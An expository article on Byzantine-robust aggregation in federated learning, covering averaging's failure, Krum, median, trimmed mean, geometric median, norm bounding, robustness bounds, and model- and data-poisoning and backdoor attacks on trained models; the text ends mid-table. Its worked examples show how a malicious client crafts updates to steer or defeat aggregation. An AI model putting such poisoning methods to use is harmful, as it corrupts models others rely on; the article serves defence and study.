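# Byzantine-Robust Aggregation in Distributed and Federated Learning, and the Model Poisoning Attacks Against It

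## What does it mean for machine learning to tolerate Byzantine participants?

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong or malicious results. Normally a central server collects a vector of numbers from every participant and averages them. One bad participant can move that average to any value, so robust methods instead use a function that keeps the result near what the honest participants sent. *Byzantine Machine Learning*, a primer on the field, defines the task as training an accurate model despite nodes that hold corrupt data or misbehave arbitrarily.

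### One round of training

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which form a vector x of d numbers. In a large neural network, d can reach hundreds of billions. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of data. The gradient of the loss points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving x in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves computation by estimating each gradient from a small random sample of the data.

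Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the standard way to split this work. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to n clients (data-centre papers call them workers). Each client i computes a gradient estimate vᵢ on its own data and sends it back; this vector is the client's update. The server then applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns the n updates into one vector, and takes a step of size γ:

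xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · F(v₁, …, vₙ)

If a client sends nothing, the server counts its update as zero. F is usually the average, because averaging n honest estimates that scatter independently around the true gradient divides their variance by n.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, adapted this scheme from data centres to phones and called the result federated learning. The raw data, such as typed text or photos, stay on the phone, which sends only updates to the server. The paper presents two algorithms. In FedSGD, each client k in the round computes one gradient gₖ over its local data, and the server updates the model using the weighted average Σₖ (mₖ/m) gₖ, where client k holds mₖ of the m training examples. In FedAvg, each client makes E passes over its data in batches of B examples, taking E·mₖ/B gradient steps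 on its own copy of the model before it reports. Its update is the difference between the model it ends with and the model it received. With one pass and a single batch holding all the local data, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD. The extra local work is worthwhile because phones compute quickly but upload slowly. In the paper's experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronised SGD.

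In a data centre, the operator can shuffle the data so that every machine holds a random sample from the same pool. The data are then independent and identically distributed (IID), and honest updates differ only by sampling noise. A phone, by contrast, holds what one person typed, so data across phones are heterogeneous, or non-IID, and two honest phones can send updates that point in very different directions.

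Federations come in two main sizes, which Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) named cross-device and cross-silo in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. A cross-device federation has a million to ten billion phones or other devices. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for each round and runs 500 to 10,000 rounds, so a given device will probably take part at most once. In each round, 5% or more of the devices picked drop out before they report. A cross-silo federation joins 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which are nearly always online and usually take part in every round. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) still makes the same distinction.

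### From generals to gradients

The word "Byzantine" comes from a story. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined divisions of an army camped around an enemy city, whose generals can communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan. Some generals are traitors. In the core version a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order is the one he sent. (The generals were Albanian in the first draft. Lamport's own note on the paper recalls that a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania who might mind.)

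With ordinary unsigned messages, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so three generals cannot tolerate one traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying, because the messages are the same in both cases.

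A Byzantine fault is one in which a component may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different recipients. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of Blanchard and colleagues' paper, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes alongside deliberate attack. A defence that works no matter what f of the n clients send covers all of these. This breadth makes the definition appealing, but it can also make it seem excessive.

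Success means something different in the learning problem than in the generals' problem. Loyal lieutenants must end up with the same order, and Lamport and colleagues proved that agreeing on an attack time to within ten minutes is just as hard as agreeing exactly. In training with a reliable server, agreement is automatic because the server computes one vector and sends it to everybody. The remaining requirement, which the 1982 paper mentioned but deliberately left informal, is that a few traitors should not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues suggested combining the generals' opinions by a robust method such as a majority vote. Majority voting works for a choice between attack and retreat but does not carry over directly to gradients, since honest clients with different data rightly send different vectors, and no two of those vectors may be the same.

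Blanchard and colleagues considered using the classical remedy, state machine replication, in which every machine carries out the same steps and the machines check one another. They rejected both ways of doing this. In the first, the machines agree on a data sample and each computes the update from it, so they all repeat the same heavy computation and lose the benefit of dividing the work. In the second, they agree only on the update, so they cannot check that the machine that proposed it computed it from real data.

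So the target has to be closeness rather than equality. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020) gives one exact form, called averaging agreement, for networks in which the clients train without a server. Let x̄ be the average of the honest input vectors, Δ a measure of how far apart those inputs lie, and ȳ the average of the honest clients' outputs. For a deterministic algorithm the condition is

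‖ȳ − x̄‖ ≤ C · Δ

for some constant C, whatever the Byzantine clients do. (A second condition forces the honest outputs towards one another, which a single server achieves automatically.) If all honest clients send the same vector, Δ is zero and the output must be exactly that vector. If they disagree widely, the algorithm may miss by a wide margin and still satisfy the definition. The honest clients' own disagreement sets the scale of the permitted error, and that makes heterogeneous data awkward from the outset.

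Tolerance has to include useful learning, so the condition also rules out a server that outputs zero every round. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) points out that such a server is immune to Byzantine clients but learns nothing.

### Why averaging fails

Blanchard and colleagues proved in two lines that averaging cannot meet any such standard. Take any rule that is a fixed linear combination of the updates,

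F(v₁, …, vₙ) = λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ,

with no weight equal to zero. Averaging is the case in which every weight is 1/n, and the weights mₖ/m in FedSGD and FedAvg fit the same form. Suppose client n is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector u of its choosing. It sends

vₙ = (u − λ₁v₁ − … − λₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Substitute this into the formula for F and every honest term cancels, leaving exactly u.

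For example, suppose a server averages one-dimensional updates from five clients. Four honest clients send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, which average 1. The fifth client wants to reverse the server's step by making the overall average −1, so it sends 5 × (−1) − 4 = −9. The average is then (4 − 9)/5 = −1. If the fifth client does this every round, the loss goes up when it should go down.

An attacker must know the other updates to control the result exactly, but can do damage without seeing any of them by sending a vector so large that it swamps the rest. Choosing different fixed weights does not solve the problem, because the server could set the bad client's weight to zero only if it already knew which client was bad. A robust aggregation rule therefore has to let each update's influence depend on the updates themselves, which makes the rule nonlinear. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed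 in the same paper, selects one update by its distances to its nearest neighbours. The −9 in the example above is easy to spot, but an attacker who expects the server to look for outliers will send a less extreme value.

### Kinds of poisoning

Attackers differ in where they interfere. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and writes the update directly, as in the proof above. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the client then computes its update normally. Every data poisoning attack produces an altered update, so it is a special case of model poisoning, but the converse is not obvious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the gap with the function max(a, b), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. A model poisoner can submit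 a gradient of 7, which no corruption of the data could produce.

Researchers have debated how much this difference matters, because data poisoning looks far more plausible in practice and defending against the stronger attacks that the Byzantine definition allows could be overkill. Avent and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that model poisoning is provably stronger than data poisoning, but knew of no formal result. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, then proved that data poisoning can reproduce the effect of any gradient attack in personalised federated learning, where each client ends up with its own model, provided the system learns accurately from enough honest data. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves that the Byzantine threat is strictly stronger,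 but that the best learning guarantees a gradient-based algorithm can achieve against it are also optimal against data poisoning.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) shows that Byzantine attacks and data poisoning do differ in their effect on generalisation error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on fresh data. For some data distributions, a Byzantine attack gives this error a strictly worse rate of convergence than the worst possible data poisoning does. The 2024 and 2025 results seem compatible, since the 2024 guarantee covers how well training fits the honest clients' data and does not extend to new data.

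Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. The drop can be small. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a handwriting model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack and reaches 78 to 82% under one. Its operator, with no clean run for comparison, may well conclude that 82% is the best available. A backdoor attack preserves general accuracy and makes the model err only on inputs the attacker chooses. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker teaches an image classifier to label green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark appears. Some backdoors need no mark, and the model mislabels every green car. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of backdoored test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants.

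Terminology varies. Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" interchangeably, while Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reserve "backdoor" for targeted attacks that use a trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies general disruption as a loss of availability and the steering of particular predictions as a loss of integrity. Some attacks are partly targeted and partly untargeted, such as one that ruins accuracy for all but a few favoured clients. The Byzantine model developed around untargeted harm, and Avent and colleagues treat a Byzantine attack as the worst case of an untargeted one.

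### The dimensions of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker can do and know. Calling an aggregation rule robust means little without one. Most of the disagreements in this field come from differences in six dimensions of the threat model.

| Dimension | Easier for the defender | Harder for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clients controlled (f of n) | One client, or a small fraction | Close to half, or more |
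| Knowledge of other clients' updates | Only what reaches the attacker's own devices | Every honest update in the current round |
| Knowledge of the aggregation rule | None | The exact rule |
| Collusion | Each Byzantine client acts alone | Byzantine clients pool information and coordinate |
| Rounds attended | One | All |
| The server | Honest, and able to inspect each update | Compromised, absent, or unable to see single updates |

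One Byzantine client is a much greater threat among five hospitals than among a million phones. When the server selects clients at random, the number of Byzantine clients in a round, f, varies from round to round. If an attacker holds 10% of a large population and the server draws 50 devices at random, the average round contains 5 Byzantine clients, but about one round in forty contains 10 or more, exceeding the limit of a rule that tolerates up to 9. Khan and colleagues adopt 20% Byzantine clients as a common benchmark in experiments, though whether anyone could control that share of a deployed system is disputed.

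Theoretical work usually makes worst-case assumptions about what the attacker knows. The Byzantine clients of Blanchard and colleagues know the aggregation rule and every honest update, and they cooperate. A guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones, so the assumption is useful even if no such attacker exists. Attack papers vary more in what they assume. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) defines an attacker with full knowledge as one that has the code and data of all clients, and an attacker with partial knowledge as one that has only those of the clients it controls. Whether the attacker knows the aggregation rule is a separate assumption. An attack designed with knowledge of the specific defence in use is called an adaptive attack, though Avent and colleagues use "adaptability" to mean the ability to change the attack during training.

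Collusion is difficult in a large federation. Mouri and colleagues point out that if 20% of a million devices colluded, 200,000 devices would have to exchange information every round without anyone noticing. They define a non-colluding attack as one in which compromised clients share no information while generating their updates. These clients may still have a common goal, as when identical malware infects each phone and then acts on its own. Clients can also collude across rounds, with those in earlier rounds passing what they learned to those in later ones.

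How often a client participates depends mostly on the type of federation. A malicious hospital in a cross-silo project can attack in every round and adapt its attack between rounds, whereas a single phone may get only one chance. Infrequent participation also limits the defender, since a server cannot build a record of a client it will never see again.

Most of the theory assumes that the server is reliable. Blanchard and colleagues make this assumption and note that replicating the server by classical methods would remove the single point of failure. The assumption matters because whoever controls the server can poison the model at will, and no aggregation rule running on that server can prevent it. Even an honest server may be unable to apply most robust rules, because they compare individual updates, and a federation that promises its members privacy may forbid the server to look at those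 updates.

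## How do robust aggregation rules decide which updates to trust?

A server with no data of its own and no record of its clients can judge an update mainly by its length and its distance from the other updates. The basic robust aggregation rules use these two quantities. Most of them assume that honest clients form a majority and that their updates lie fairly close together. The median and the trimmed mean filter each coordinate separately. Krum and Multi-Krum compare whole vectors and drop some of them. The geometric median and norm bounding keep every vector but limit how much any single one can affect the result.

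One small example can illustrate all of these rules. Seven clients each send a single number. Five are honest and send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02. The other two are Byzantine and both send −10. The mean of all seven is about −2.13, so a server that averages the updates takes a step about twice as long as the honest average, in the opposite direction.

### Filtering each coordinate

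For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the d coordinates in turn, sorts the n values that the clients sent for that coordinate, and keeps the middle one. For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, it sorts in the same way, drops the b smallest and the b largest values, and averages the rest. If Uₖ is the set of values left in coordinate k, the output there is

F(v₁, …, vₙ)[k] = (1 / (n − 2b)) · Σ_{x ∈ Uₖ} x

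Sorted, the seven values are −10, −10, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. The median is 0.9. Trimming with b = 2 removes the two lowest values and the two highest, leaving 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, whose mean is about 0.87. Both results are slightly below the honest clients' mean of 1.02 because the two Byzantine values are at the bottom of the list and shift its middle down.

Byzantine clients can shift a trimmed mean, but not outside the range of the honest values, provided that the number of values the server drops from each end, b, is at least the number of Byzantine clients, f. If a Byzantine value survives the trimming, the server has dropped b values below it and b above it. The other f − 1 Byzantine clients cannot account for all the dropped values on either side, so at least one honest value lies below the survivor and another lies above it. The same reasoning applies to the median when f is less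 than half the total number of clients.

The trimmed mean therefore depends on a good estimate of f. With b = 1 in the example, one −10 stays in and the result is −1.26. Setting b too high is safe but discards honest values. The median needs no such estimate and would tolerate three Byzantine clients out of seven.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* analyses the median and the trimmed mean on the assumption that every client draws its data from the same distribution. The analysis of the median requires the honest gradients to have bounded variance and skewness. Skewness matters because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean, even without an attacker. The trimmed mean requires thinner tails, with very large honest values being exponentially rare. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes both rules as simple,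 fast and good in low dimensions, but not optimal in how their error depends on the dimension d.

### Filtering whole vectors

The server can instead keep or drop each client's update as a whole. Blanchard and colleagues showed that the obvious method, picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, works against one Byzantine client but fails against two. This method always picks the update nearest the overall average, which the attackers can move. In the example, suppose one Byzantine client sends −10 and the other sends −0.82. The average of all seven updates is then −0.82, so the server picks the second client's update. If the first client sends −1,000 instead, the second can get its update picked by sending about −166.

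The problem comes from including distances to faraway vectors. One solution is to check every group of n − f updates and use the one whose updates are closest together. But the number of groups grows quickly, from 21 with seven clients and f = 2 to more than 10²⁰ with 100 clients and f = 20.

Krum gets a similar effect cheaply. (The name is that of a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) The server gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

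s(i) = Σ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates vⱼ nearest to vᵢ

It then outputs the update with the lowest score. With n = 7 and f = 2, each value has three neighbours.

| Value sent | Three nearest other values | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.11 |
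| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −10 (each of the two) | −10, 0.7, 0.9 | 0 + 114.49 + 118.81 | 233.30 |

Krum picks 0.9. It scores each value by its distances to its three nearest neighbours. The two −10s are at distance zero from each other, but the other two neighbours of each are honest values more than ten units away. The proof requires 2f + 2 < n, which guarantees that every update, honest or malicious, has at least one honest update among the neighbours used to score it.

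Seven clients are too few for Krum to tolerate f = 3, because it would count only two neighbours per client, and three clients that all sent −10 would each score zero, the best possible score. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) avoids this problem with a variant that counts n − f − 1 neighbours and tolerates any f below n/2.

A Byzantine update can still win, but the proof limits the harm it can do. Each honest update has f + 1 others outside its neighbourhood. At most f of those are Byzantine, so at least one honest update lies farther away than any of the neighbours. Distances between honest updates therefore cap every honest score. The winner cannot score worse than an honest update, so the spread of the honest updates limits how far a Byzantine winner can be from them.

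This helps only if the spread of honest updates is small. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent, identically distributed and unbiased estimates of the true gradient, and that their spread is small compared with the gradient's length. Clients can reduce the spread by computing each gradient on a larger batch of data.

Multi-Krum keeps several updates instead of one. In the original version, the server runs Krum, removes the selected update from the pool, and repeats until it has selected m updates, which it then averages. This multiplies the work by m and requires 2f + 2 < n − m. Blanchard and colleagues also suggested computing the scores only once and averaging the m updates with the lowest scores, but they did not prove that this version is resilient. *Byzantine Machine Learning* uses this simpler version and gives bounds on its worst-case error.

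In the example, with m = 3 the rule averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to give 1.0, and with m = 5 it gives exactly the honest average of 1.02. With m = 6, the average includes one of the −10s and drops to −0.82. Choosing m well therefore depends on knowing f.

Practitioners mostly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, according to *Byzantine Machine Learning*, which cites several comparisons in which Multi-Krum was both more robust and faster. The federated learning framework Flower defines Krum as a special case of Multi-Krum in *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*. Bulyan combines the two kinds of filter by first selecting whole vectors and then filtering each coordinate of the selected vectors.

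### Limiting each vector's pull

The mean is the point that minimises the sum of squared distances to all the updates. In that sum a client's pull grows with its distance, which is why one remote update can drag the mean anywhere. The geometric median instead minimises the plain sum of distances:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = the vector z that minimises Σᵢ αᵢ ‖z − vᵢ‖

where αᵢ is the weight of client i. Now every client of equal weight pulls equally hard, however far away it is. In one dimension the pulls balance at the ordinary median, so the seven clients give 0.9, and would still give 0.9 if the attackers sent −10,000. In higher dimensions the geometric median generally differs from the coordinate-wise median, because it treats each update as a single point.

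*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) applied this idea to batches of clients. The server divides the clients into k batches, averages the gradients in each, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. Averaging within a batch reduces noise, but a single Byzantine client can corrupt its batch's average, so the defense works only if fewer than half the batches contain a Byzantine client.

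Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, dropped the batches and applied the geometric median to the models that clients return after several local training steps. They call the method RFA. It needs no estimate of f and tolerates corrupted updates carrying up to half the total weight. If θ is the corrupted share and z any reference point, the exact geometric median lies within

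2 · (1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) · (the largest distance from z to an honest update)

of z. The factor grows without limit as θ approaches one half. For the seven clients θ is 2/7 and the factor is 10/3. Taking the honest average as z, the largest honest distance is 0.38, so the bound allows an error of about 1.27. The actual error is 0.12. A bound that holds against every possible attack will look pessimistic beside one as clumsy as this.

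No simple formula gives the geometric median of many vectors, so the server approximates it by repeated averaging, using a version of Weiszfeld's algorithm. *FedSECA* (2024) gives the step as

v_new = Σᵢ βᵢ vᵢ / Σᵢ βᵢ, with βᵢ = αᵢ / max(ε, ‖v_old − vᵢ‖)

Updates far from the current estimate get small weights, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Starting from the plain mean of −2.13, three steps in the example give −0.51, 0.34 and 0.69. The two −10s together have 29% of the weight at the start and about 2% at the end. *FedSECA* also uses three steps in its experiments. In this example, three steps leave the estimate about 0.2 below the true geometric median.

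Pillutla and colleagues chose this algorithm because each step is a weighted average, which a server can compute through a protocol that hides individual updates. With it, RFA needs about three times as much communication as FedAvg. They assume that corrupted clients follow the averaging protocol even when they submit false updates, so their attacker is weaker than a fully Byzantine one.

Norm bounding limits the length of each update directly, without comparing clients at all. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) starts from the observation that an attacker who wants to outweigh many honest clients is likely to send a very long update. The server could ignore any update longer than a threshold M. With M = 1.5 in the example, that removes both −10s and leaves exactly 1.02. But an attacker who knows M will stay just inside it. Against such an attacker, ignoring long updates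 protects no better than shortening them to length M, so the paper studies this clipping rule:

clipped update = vᵢ / max(1, ‖vᵢ‖/M)

The server then combines the clipped updates as usual. With M = 1.5, the two −10s become −1.5 each, and the average is 0.3. The step now points the right way but is less than a third of the proper length. No choice of M raises the average above about 0.37, because a smaller threshold also shortens the honest updates. If M exceeds 2.55, the average turns negative again.

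Norm bounding thus has no fixed number of Byzantine clients at which it fails. Together, f Byzantine clients can contribute at most fM/n to the average, and the effect of that contribution depends on how strongly the honest clients agree. The method requires only that M suit the usual length of an honest update, so honest updates need not resemble one another. Because clipping keeps an update's direction, an attacker can still push the average in any direction, but less strongly. A later refinement, centred clipping, measures length from a moving reference point instead of from zero.

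### The price when everyone is honest

A server runs its aggregation rule in every round, including all those in which nobody attacks.

| Rule | What the server must choose | Work per round | What it discards if all clients are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Nothing | About nd log n, by sorting | All but the middle of each coordinate's values |
| Trimmed mean | b, at least f | About nd log n, by sorting | 2b values in each coordinate |
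| Krum | f | n²(d + log n) | n − 1 of the n updates |
| Multi-Krum (one scoring) | f and m | n²(d + log n) | n − m of the n updates |
| Geometric median | Number of steps | nd per step | Nothing outright, but distant updates count less |
| Norm bounding | M | nd | The excess length of updates longer than M |

Plain averaging takes about nd operations. Krum takes about n times as many because it measures the distance between every pair of clients' updates. The extra computation is trivial with ten hospitals but considerable with a thousand phones.

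The greater loss is usually in accuracy. Krum returns one client's update, with about one client's noise, so it gives up the noise reduction that averaging provides. If a hundred honest clients each compute a gradient, Krum discards 99 of them. *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report on a robust training system called AggregaThor, criticizes Krum for the same reason. It proves that when no client is Byzantine, Multi-Krum runs at √(m/n) times the speed of averaging, where m is the number of updates kept out of n. Keeping 80 updates out of 100 gives about 89% of full speed, while keeping only one would give 10%.

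The median discards less information than its row in the table suggests, because every value helps determine which one is in the middle. For a large number of normally distributed values, the variance of the median is about 1.57 times that of the mean, which is roughly the variance the mean would have if a third of the clients were missing.

That figure assumes that the honest values scatter evenly around a common centre. Suppose instead that three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because each has data about a different feature. The mean is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the model unchanged. Krum would keep one client's update and discard the other two. Norm bounding with M = 1 would leave all three updates intact. Of the robust rules, norm bounding distorts the mean least when every client is honest, but it gave the weakest protection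 in the seven-client example.

### The first experiments

The first tests of the median and trimmed mean, in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The experimenters shuffled its 60,000 training images and divided them equally among simulated clients, so the data were IID. In the two gradient descent tests, the Byzantine clients replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that 0 became 9, and then computed their gradients normally. In a third test, each client trained a model to completion on its own data and communicated only once, and the Byzantine client used random labels.

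| Model | Clients (Byzantine) | Mean, no attack | Mean, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 10 (1) | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |
| Logistic regression, one round | 10 (1) | 91.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | not tested |

With 40 clients, both rules recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the attack. With 10 clients and a neural network, the median's accuracy was still about seven points below that of the mean without an attack. The published tables don't include results for the median without an attack, so it is unclear how much of this gap came from the attack and how much from the median itself. The trimmed mean also had an advantage, because the experimenters set its trimming fraction to the true share of Byzantine clients, which a real server would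 not know.

These attackers used label flipping, a form of data poisoning that produces gradients with moderate values, which are hard to spot by size. The tests of Krum used much cruder attackers, which the survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) calls Gaussian and omniscient. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) defines a Gaussian attacker as one that sends random noise with a large variance, and an omniscient attacker as one that sends the sum of the honest gradients multiplied by a large negative number. The omniscient attack resembles the −10s in the example.

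According to the referees' reports on the conference paper by Blanchard and colleagues, those tests used MNIST and spambase, a set of 4,601 emails for training spam filters. Honest clients computed gradients on batches of only three examples, and in the main comparison a third of the clients were Byzantine. Krum did much better than averaging under attack, but much worse when there was no attack.

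The paper measured this drawback at round 500, for several batch sizes. One referee objected that this was early in training, because even with batches of 100, the server would have used 50,000 examples by then, less than one pass through MNIST. The same referee questioned the choice of m = n − f for Multi-Krum, which assumes that the server knows the number of attackers, as the trimmed mean also does.

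Another referee voted against the paper, arguing that nobody would accept Krum's loss of accuracy unless they were certain that at least 33% of clients were Byzantine. The complaint about accuracy was fair, and Multi-Krum is largely an answer to it. The 33% threshold is harder to defend, because it was just the share used in the experiment, and averaging fails with even one Byzantine client.

In *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the Gaussian attack to the Krum paper. They list Krum, Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median and RFA among the rules that are effective against such simple attacks. None of the attackers in these first experiments, including those that flipped labels, tailored their updates to the server's aggregation rule.

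## What do the proofs guarantee, and what does high dimension take away?

A robustness proof covers every attack its assumptions allow, including attacks tailored to the aggregation rule, while an experiment covers only the attacks tested. The guarantee also depends on how the proof defines robustness, and researchers have revised that definition several times since 2017.

### From an angle to a coefficient

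The definition that came with Krum concerns the direction of the server's step. Suppose the honest updates are independent random vectors whose mean is the true gradient g, and the f Byzantine updates may depend on them in any way. Blanchard and colleagues call a rule F (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for some angle α below 90 degrees, if

⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

Here E F is the rule's average output, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point broadly the same way. A further condition limits the second, third and fourth moments of the output's length in terms of those of an honest update. Together, the conditions require that the steps go downhill on average and that occasional huge steps don't undo the progress. According to *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, a rule that meets both conditions drives the gradient to zero with probability one, given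 standard assumptions about the loss.

Krum meets them if 2f + 2 < n and

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where σ is the typical noise in one coordinate of an honest update and η is a factor that depends on n and f. With 20 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, η is about 9.5, so the total noise in one honest update, √d · σ, must stay below about a tenth of the gradient's length. The gradient shrinks as training approaches an optimum, but the sampling noise usually doesn't shrink with it, so sooner or later the condition fails. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* lists this among the assumptions that practice often violates, with the result that the defences fail under attack.

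That 2022 paper proposed a definition with no assumption about where the vectors come from. A rule is (f, λ)-resilient averaging if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them, the distance between its output and the average v̄_S of S is at most λ times the largest distance between two members of S. The condition has to hold for every S because the server doesn't know which n − f clients are honest.

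Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, kept this form but measured the error against the variance. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for all vectors and every S of size n − f,

‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i ∈ S} ‖vᵢ − v̄_S‖²

In words, the squared error against the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. In the earlier example with seven clients, the honest values had a variance of 0.054 and the median missed their average by 0.12, so the ratio of squared error to variance was 0.27. For the plain mean, the ratio was about 185, and it grows without limit as the false value grows, so no finite κ works for the mean. The median's κ must cover the worst possible attack, so it may be larger than the 0.27 measured against this one clumsy attack.

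A rule that is robust with κ = 5 is also robust with κ = 6, so a large published κ may come from a loose proof rather than a weak rule. *Byzantine Machine Learning*, which appeared in February 2026, removes the ambiguity by defining the robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest κ that works:

κ*(F) = the supremum, over all v₁, …, vₙ and all S, of ‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄_S‖² / ((1/|S|) Σ_{i ∈ S} ‖vᵢ − v̄_S‖²)

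Each rule has exactly one κ* for given n and f, but it is hard to calculate. Any single attack gives a lower bound on κ*, while an upper bound needs a proof that covers all attacks. For the common rules, the best known lower and upper bounds do not yet match.

### Where training stops

The point of κ is that it fits directly into a theorem about training. Let Q be the average loss over the honest clients' data, Q* its lowest possible value, and L a constant that limits how quickly its gradient can change. Let G² bound the variance of the honest clients' gradients at any model. Each honest client uses all its data in every round, and the server takes steps of size 1/L. After T rounds the server keeps the model x̂ at which the aggregate was shortest. Allouah and colleagues prove that

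‖∇Q(x̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (Q(x₀) − Q*) / T

One round of training shows where κ comes from. If g is the true gradient and F the aggregate, smoothness gives

new loss ≤ old loss − (‖g‖² − ‖F − g‖²) / (2L)

So the loss falls as long as the gradient is longer than the aggregation error, which is at most √κ · G by the definition of κ. No attack can stop progress while the gradient is longer than this bound, but attackers may be able to cancel a shorter gradient. The theorem's factor of 4 is larger than this argument alone requires because the server can't measure the true gradient and has to choose its final model by the length of the aggregate.

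More rounds shrink the second term of the bound toward zero but leave 4κG² unchanged. The theorem therefore guarantees that training reaches a region where the gradient is small, but not that it reaches the optimum. Even a point with zero gradient can be a saddle point or a poor local minimum of a neural network's loss. If the honest gradients agree exactly, G is zero and the region shrinks to the points where the gradient is zero, but no algorithm can eliminate the region when the clients' data differ.

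### The limit at one half

No rule can have κ* below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this using only inputs of 0 and 1. For example, suppose 16 of 20 clients send 0 and the other 4 send 1. If the 4 that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest clients agree exactly, their variance is zero, and the rule must output exactly 0. The server receives the same 20 values if the Byzantine clients are instead 4 of those that sent 0, so the rule must output 0 in that case too. The honest average is then 4/16 = 0.25, which gives a squared error of 0.0625. The honest variance is 0.1875, so the ratio of squared error to variance is one third, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 20 and f = 4.

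The bound grows quickly as f approaches half of n. With 20 clients it is 0.06 for f = 1, 0.33 for f = 4 and 4.5 for f = 9. The guarantee is impossible when f is 10 or more. For example, if ten clients send 0 and ten send 1, the definition requires an output of 0 if the first ten are honest and 1 if the others are, but the updates are the same in both cases. This argument applies to any rule that uses only the updates, so a server can tolerate half or more of the clients being Byzantine only if it has other information, such as trusted data of its own.

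### Twenty clients, four of them Byzantine

The table below lists the known bounds for this case. For each upper bound, the last column shows the largest final gradient norm that the convergence theorem allows after many rounds, as a multiple of G.

| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most | Final gradient, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | no limit | no limit |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.7 | 3.3 G |
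| Median, geometric median | 1 | 7.1 | 5.3 G |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.8 | 5.6 G |
| Multi-Krum, averaging n − f = 16 updates | 1.33 | 4.4 | 4.2 G |

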